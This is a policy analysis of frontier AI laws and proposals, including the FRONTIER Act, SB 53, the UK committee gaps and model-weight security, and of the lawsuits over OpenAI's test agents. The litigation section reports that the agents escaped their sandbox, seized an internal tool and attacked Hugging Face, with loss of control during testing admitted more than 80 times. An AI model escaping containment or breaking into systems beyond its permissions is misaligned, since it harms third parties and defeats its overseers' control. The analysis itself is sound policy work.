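| Developer | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents |
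| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development | Publish and follow a framework; have a yearly independent audit; register |
| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending | Hire a licensed verifier with continuous access to unredacted material |

Unlike SB 53, the middle tier would cover a heavily funded lab with little revenue. But it would exclude a company with $600 million in annual revenue that spent less than $1 billion on AI over three years.

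The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them at least once a year. A company could then no longer meet the publish-and-follow duty with an empty framework.

The verifiers would have to be independent of the AI industry. They would judge whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier could lose its licence if the models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected.

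That standard is quite different from Anthropic's "strong argument". Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $500 billion but add a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected cost is $100 billion, so the model could pass under the bill, but its developer could hardly make a strong argument that the model did not make catastrophe significantly more likely. The bill's standard also requires someone to estimate the value of very uncertain benefits, and the developer's estimate will usually be the most optimistic.

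If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding. The company could challenge the order, and the government would have to justify it. A company that ignored an order could face a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be criminal.

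Even the ordinary penalty, up to $1 million per violation per day, is much larger than California's. A company that refused an audit for 90 days could owe $90 million. But an order requires an "imminent" risk, which is a hard standard to meet, and a verifier that found a serious but distant risk would not have to refer it to the secretary.

#### Attempts to override state laws

The bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The bill would leave generally applicable laws in place, and state attorneys general could choose to receive reports and help enforce the federal law. SB 53 gives way in any case to federal law that overrides it.

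This is narrower than earlier attempts to override state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a larger package, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. That December, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a single national framework, and Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn meant to put it into law. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so Congress or the courts would have to act.

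In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have restricted state laws for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026). Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but argues that it would do more harm than good because of its "sweeping preemption".

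Bullock's objection is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, because the bill mostly replaces state duties with stronger federal ones. If it passed in its present form, labs would face audits, licensed verifiers and possible stop orders in place of the state laws it overrides. The danger is that Congress keeps the override of state law but weakens the rest of the bill, which might leave states with no power to fill the gap.

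The other obstacle is Trump, who wants one national rulebook in place of state laws but has continued to oppose federal safety legislation since the September accord. The new Democratic majorities may help pass a bill, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Bullock, however, sees a remarkable shift in the administration's statements and actions since Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Officials had spent the previous months dismissing national security concerns about AI.

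### The United Kingdom

Britain has a well-regarded testing body, the AI Security Institute, but no statute on frontier AI. The institute can examine a model before release only if the company agrees. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when public and company assessments differ. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps. Laws or proposals elsewhere address most of them.

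| Gap in the UK framework | Nearest rule elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Statutory access to models | EU power to evaluate models |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Illinois audits from 2028 |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | Reports on internal use in California and New York |
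| Safety evidence before release | EU Code's report on each model |
| Mandatory incident reporting | New York's 72-hour rule |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | EU power to restrict or recall models |
| Safeguards for irreversible release, such as publishing weights | EU duties, which also apply to open-weight models with systemic risk |
| Liability and redress | None in the two state laws, which do not let victims sue for a breach |
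| Protection for whistleblowers | SB 53's ban on retaliation against safety staff |

A law requiring developers to publish a safety framework and follow it would close few of these gaps. The committee wants government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. It also proposes a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, which would make a company responsible for the result whatever its framework contained. But the committee concedes that most of the leading models come from US and Chinese companies outside the UK's jurisdiction.

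Other parliamentarians had reached similar conclusions. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the UK's legal landscape "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) and found that no single body coordinates AI regulation.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham intends to seek an international agreement first. On 30 November he told MPs that people must always keep control of AI systems, a position set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He quoted a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The institute reported that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development.

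Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact would be part of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks among the compact's aims. These aims address several of the gaps the committee identified, but the compact would not fill them unless countries turned it into law. It is also unclear whether the compact would bind the countries that joined.

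Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek common safeguards before it introduces dedicated domestic legislation. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the United States and China to join. If either holds out, Britain could spend 2027 negotiating and end the year without the access and stopping powers that Parliament could have granted without an international agreement.

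### Chinese developers

China has binding rules on AI, but they deal mainly with public services and content. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities if it offers the public in China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. The 2023 measures exempt research and development not offered to the public, so they do little about dangerous internal models. They also don't require a framework for catastrophic risk like the one California requires.

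Foreign laws can apply to Chinese developers too. The EU Act covers any provider that puts a model on the European market, and SB 53 does not limit its definition of a developer to US companies. But a regulator has little power over a company with no local office or revenue. After a developer publishes a model's weights, a recall can stop official distribution but does not remove copies already downloaded.

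### Protecting model weights under each law

No current law explicitly requires security near RAND SL4, the level aimed at state hackers that Anthropic recommends for novel weapons and automated research.

| Law or proposal | SL4 required? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, only a description of security | The lab describes how it protects unreleased weights, then does what it described |
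| RAISE Act | No, only a description of security | The same, in detail |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably only a description | Framework similar to those of the other states, with audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | No level named | "Adequate" protection for the model and its physical infrastructure |
| EU Code of Practice | No level named | The lab sets a security goal that covers at least insiders and outside attackers other than states |
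| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Not in the bill, but regulations could require it | The framework covers the security of non-public weights and meets official minimum requirements |
| UK | Silent | No frontier AI statute |
| China | Silent | General cybersecurity duties |

The state laws can perversely favor a lab with weaker security. Suppose one lab promises only to stop ordinary criminals, which is about SL2, and does so. Another promises SL4 but reaches only SL3. The second lab has broken the law even though its security is better. A cautious company would respond by promising less, or by putting its more ambitious plans in a separate document as goals rather than commitments.

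The EU's "adequate" standard could in principle require much more. The Commission might argue that protection against criminals is inadequate for a model that a foreign state would strongly want to steal. A company would reply that it had met the Code, whose minimum does not include state attackers. The Code also exempts a model from its security commitment if someone has already published the weights of a more capable one. This exemption is reasonable while thieves could download the better model instead, but one company's decision to publish its weights can therefore reduce other companies' duties.

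The laws also differ on when a lab must report a theft of model weights. In California and New York, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, the lab might not have to report the theft to the state. The FRONTIER Act's text has no such condition, so any unauthorised access to the weights would count. Under the EU Code, companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights.

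The FRONTIER Act is the most plausible route to an SL4 requirement because the Under Secretary could add SL4 to the minimum requirements without another vote in Congress. The Under Secretary could phase it in to give labs time to comply, starting with labs whose models had crossed the threshold for automated research.

### The case against binding rules

Critics worry that statutes will lock in today's ideas about safety. Anthropic gave the same reason for dropping fixed lists of controls from its policy. Hochul, by contrast, found the duties in the first RAISE bill not specific enough. Legislators therefore have to choose between precise rules that may become outdated and general rules that leave companies unsure what is required.

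Legislators can reduce the problem by putting the goal in the statute and letting an agency update the details. New York's office can make new rules, and the Under Secretary would have to review the federal minimum requirements every year. This approach needs competent officials, and it gives the industry another body to lobby. Laws can also be too flexible. New York rewrote its standard before it took effect, and the EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which Gao reports will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028. Legislatures, like the labs, can change rules before they apply, but they have to do it by a public vote.

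Cost is a stronger objection for small companies, which can't spread the expense of lawyers and auditors over billions in revenue. The laws address this mainly with thresholds that exempt smaller companies. Scott Franklin, a Republican congressman who supports the FRONTIER Act, says it focuses on "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). However, California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that it might then need further legislation.

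The last main objection is that rules will help foreign rivals. A speaker in a House of Lords debate in June, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), said the United States hesitates to regulate because it fears falling behind China, while Britain fears impeding growth and points to Europe as a warning. The speaker replied that regulation is "not antithetical to growth". That is true of some rules, and paperwork under SB 53 is unlikely to make a leading lab lose its position. A long, compulsory pause could, unless rivals abroad faced one too.

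The objection is weakest against a rule on weight security. Building SL4 protection may slow a US lab, but a rival state that steals the lab's best model gains far more than a few months. A government that wants to stay ahead of China therefore has a reason to require such protection, even if it has no interest in Anthropic's other recommendations.

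## Lawsuits, investors and staff as enforcers

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. California still sued the company over the attack in November 2026, under much older laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices. General laws like these can give a voluntary safety statement some force, because a court can examine whether the statement was true and whether the company took the precautions it had called necessary.

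### The suits over the Hugging Face attack

In July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and commit $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff, but it had not sued by late September, when a legal non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed a case in San Francisco.

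LASST is suing OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice. LASST argues that OpenAI broke the state's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the nonprofit is asking for court orders, including one barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, whether directly or through agents. The case is not a class action and does not seek damages.

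To use that law, LASST has to show that it suffered an injury of its own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the attack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, though hours spent preparing a lawsuit don't count.

It may be harder to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly", as the computer crime law requires. Since January, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm", but that rule doesn't establish what the company knew. Federal hacking law poses a similar problem, according to Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker*, because it requires intent and nobody at OpenAI intended the hack.

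LASST's best evidence is the order of events. According to its complaint, agents had reached the internet by 26 May and took control of an internal software tool on 26 June. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July but resumed the tests two days later, and the agents attacked Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. This suggests OpenAI knew its test environment was unsafe, but not that it knew its agents were breaking into another company. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

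California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in the same court on 16 November. He does not have to show a personal injury. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested experimental models under strict control while it removed their safeguards and missed signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

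California wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits and pay $2,500 per violation, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The penalty would be $200,000 if it counted 80 incidents and $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled users.

To win the nuisance claim, California must prove a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right. Several of the state's cities and counties used this doctrine against former makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. But Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to extend it to opioid marketing, and a California court could decide that it doesn't cover software testing. If the claim succeeds, the court could order specific safeguards, whereas SB 53 lets the developer choose them.

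OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling the company out for a problem other major labs also face. He pointed to its "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what had happened (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). Bonta says OpenAI responded to his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. If the case goes ahead, the court can order OpenAI to hand over more, including internal records that no voluntary reviewer could demand. Neither suit has a reported ruling.

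### Published practices as evidence of reasonable care

A person who is harmed can also sue a lab for negligence. They must show that the lab owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their loss. A published safety framework is mainly relevant to the second point, because it can help a court decide what a reasonable lab would have done.

If most labs follow a practice, a plaintiff can argue that a lab without it was careless. A lab can also argue that it wasn't careless because most other labs don't follow the practice either, but that argument is weaker. In a 1932 US case, a storm sank barges whose tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable because a whole industry can lag behind what is reasonable. OpenAI's point that every major lab has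 trouble controlling agents would therefore not fully answer a negligence claim.

The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later expressed the test as an inequality. A defendant is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* is the probability of harm that it would remove, and *L* is the size of the loss. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to computing costs, so monitoring a $10 million test would cost $2 million. If the monitoring made a $100 million breach 5 percentage points less likely, it would prevent an expected loss of $5 million, and leaving it out would be careless. If it made the breach only 1 point less likely, it would prevent an expected loss of $1 million, and the lab could reasonably do without it. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but a lab's risk reports could supply some of them.

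When a lab breaks its own rules, courts usually treat the breach as evidence of carelessness but not proof, because they don't want to punish companies for setting themselves high standards. The evidence can still be damaging. In July, AI safety experts said that the models behind the attack may have crossed a limit in OpenAI's own policies (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). A plaintiff could cite that limit to show that OpenAI had foreseen the danger.

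US courts generally wouldn't let someone suing OpenAI over the attack use its improvements since then to prove that it had been negligent, because companies might delay repairs if those could be used against them. But someone harmed by another lab's agents next year could point to OpenAI's monitoring as a precaution that the other lab could have taken, so OpenAI's voluntary practice could raise the legal standard for its rivals.

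Plaintiffs have brought negligence claims against OpenAI over harm connected with ChatGPT. The US law firm Hagens Berman filed one for the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg after a murder-suicide, along with product liability and wrongful death claims. Such cases may establish how much care a lab owes people outside the company, but they concern conversations with a chatbot, so a court would have to adapt their reasoning to stolen weights or escaped agents.

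Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues for applying a stricter rule to advanced AI. US law already makes people who carry on some abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. If the rule covered advanced AI, juries would not have to judge complicated safeguards. Safety frameworks would also matter less in court, because a lab could not escape liability by showing that it had followed one.

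Neither kind of liability works well for the worst disasters. If a lab worth $500 billion caused $10 trillion of harm, it could pay for at most a twentieth of it, so the threat of damages would give it too little reason to be careful. An extreme catastrophe might also leave no functioning court to hear the case.

### Misleading customers

Consumer law covers false statements about safety even if nobody has been hurt. Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta has to show that OpenAI's assurances were likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone. Consumer law is the most direct way to enforce a published practice. It doesn't require a lab to monitor its tests, but it prohibits the lab from falsely advertising constant monitoring.

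Florida took this route in June. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company and Sam Altman of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings while marketing ChatGPT. Bot Mutiny reports that on 28 September Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary order to stop OpenAI developing models without independent oversight. Outside review is now mostly voluntary for labs, but the order would require it for OpenAI to continue developing models. A judge may be reluctant to grant the order because it would go far beyond correcting a misleading advertisement.

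### Misleading investors

Investors can sue over a false safety statement if it was material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important. The rest of what they must prove depends on where the statement appeared.

The rules are strictest for a registration statement such as Anthropic's S-1. Someone who buys shares sold under it can recover losses if it contains a material falsehood or a misleading omission. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, whereas SB 53 excuses false statements that were reasonable and in good faith. Suppose a lab's prospectus said that weapons filters covered every user when, as at Anthropic, a setting had turned them off for contractors. If the lab had sold 50 million shares at $100 and the price fell to $80 when the truth emerged, it could owe up to $1 billion. It could reduce that sum by proving that part of the fall had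 other causes.

For statements elsewhere, such as in a blog post or a Risk Report, investors normally have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. They also have to link the falsehood to their loss. This rule also applies to private companies that sell shares, including OpenAI.

A warning can also mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a US appeals court revived a suit against Google's parent, Alphabet, which had learned of a privacy flaw in its social network but then told investors that its risk factors had not changed. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Anthropic faced a similar risk when it warned that it "may imminently meet" its automated research threshold. It removed that risk by amending the filing to say that it had met the threshold.

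Securities law, however, protects investors from undisclosed risks, so a lab that honestly describes a grave danger to the public can keep creating it without becoming liable to its shareholders. Anthropic's original filing, as Mowshowitz interprets it, made the pacing of frontier development conditional on the rest of the industry. An investor who had read this would have little basis for claiming deception if Anthropic kept racing.

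Shareholders may also have a claim because Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. In a listed company of this kind, shareholders who together own 2 per cent of the shares, or $2 million worth if that is less, can sue if directors fail to balance these interests. But the law protects directors who made an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it. A decision to release a risky model because rivals were about to do the same would probably be protected.

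### Whether softer wording reduces exposure

A lab that calls a measure a goal or a recommendation is less likely to mislead anyone about its own conduct, but a plaintiff who accuses the lab of negligence can still use that wording against it.

| Wording | Example from Anthropic | Risk of a claim for misleading people | Use in a negligence case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of present fact | A Risk Report's description of filters in use | Highest, because the description is either true or false | A gap between description and practice suggests poor control |
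| Company commitment | To publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Significant if Anthropic never meant to keep it or knew it couldn't | A breach is evidence of carelessness |
| Public goal | To have AI search records of all critical development work | Low, unless Anthropic had secretly given up on it | Shows that Anthropic thought the measure useful |
| Industry-wide recommendation | Security near SL4 for automated research | Very low, because it is an opinion about what every lab should do | Shows that Anthropic foresaw the danger |

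Anthropic could answer the last point by showing that it could not reasonably have adopted the measure alone. This argument is good in the case of SL4, which is expensive and may need government help. It is less convincing for controls on the chief executive's access to models, because those controls would cost far less and wouldn't depend on rivals.

The difference gives lawyers a reason to advise against publishing recommendations, since it is harder to show that a lab foresaw a danger it never wrote about. But staying silent gives a lab only limited protection when its rivals publish detailed warnings about the same danger, because a court can consider what a reasonable lab should have known.

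### Who can block a decision inside a lab

Unlike most plaintiffs, people inside a company can act before a model causes harm. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy models and checks major contracts against the safety policy. The policy does not specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent, but it has a veto in only a few cases. Anthropic has to brief it regularly, but the Trust's greatest influence probably comes from appointing directors, because the board can replace the chief executive.

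| Body | What it can block | Where it can only advise or receive information |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Model development and deployment decisions that need the officer's approval | Changes to the policy, which the officer proposes and the board approves |
| Anthropic's board | Policy changes; Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk | Ordinary Risk Reports, which it receives after approval |
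| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk; the choice of outside reviewers | Ordinary Risk Reports and policy changes |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Nothing on its own | Safeguards and releases, on which leaders can overrule it |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The release of a model | Day-to-day decisions about research and testing |
| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Response plans for models that reach a warning level, under its 2025 framework | General oversight of the framework |

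OpenAI's committee has the clearest power to stop a release. It consists of directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and it can halt a release even if OpenAI's other rules would allow it. When Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that requires the company to have a committee review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. OpenAI therefore can't abolish the committee as easily as Anthropic can rewrite its policy. But the power to stop releases would not necessarily have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came from models still in testing.

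Google DeepMind's councils consist of company insiders. They may understand its models better than outside trustees would, but they are less independent of the executives whose plans they review.

### Staff who report or speak out

Employees may be the first to notice that a safeguard isn't running, though they can't veto a release. Anthropic promises to investigate every report of a possible breach of its policy and to update the board each quarter, including on reports it could not substantiate. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly, but it can decide whether to tell the public. Since early 2026, staff have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which may help people who are unsure of the facts.

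Anthropic also promises that no non-disparagement clause, a contract term against criticising the company, will stop current or former employees or job candidates from publicly raising safety concerns about it. Such a clause also may not stop anyone from disclosing that it exists. This matters because, until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of vested shares if they refused to sign a lifelong ban on criticising the company. OpenAI dropped the ban after press reports and released former staff from it.

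Public criticism by staff can also help outside enforcers. Bonta's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees, who warned of "a meaningful risk" that rapid progress leads to an irreversible loss of control. The quotation helps him argue that people at the company understood the danger.

Anthropic's promise covers criticism but does not release staff from their duty to keep secrets. Someone who resigns can tell the public that a Risk Report is misleading, but may need legal whistleblower protection to hand over the documents that prove it.
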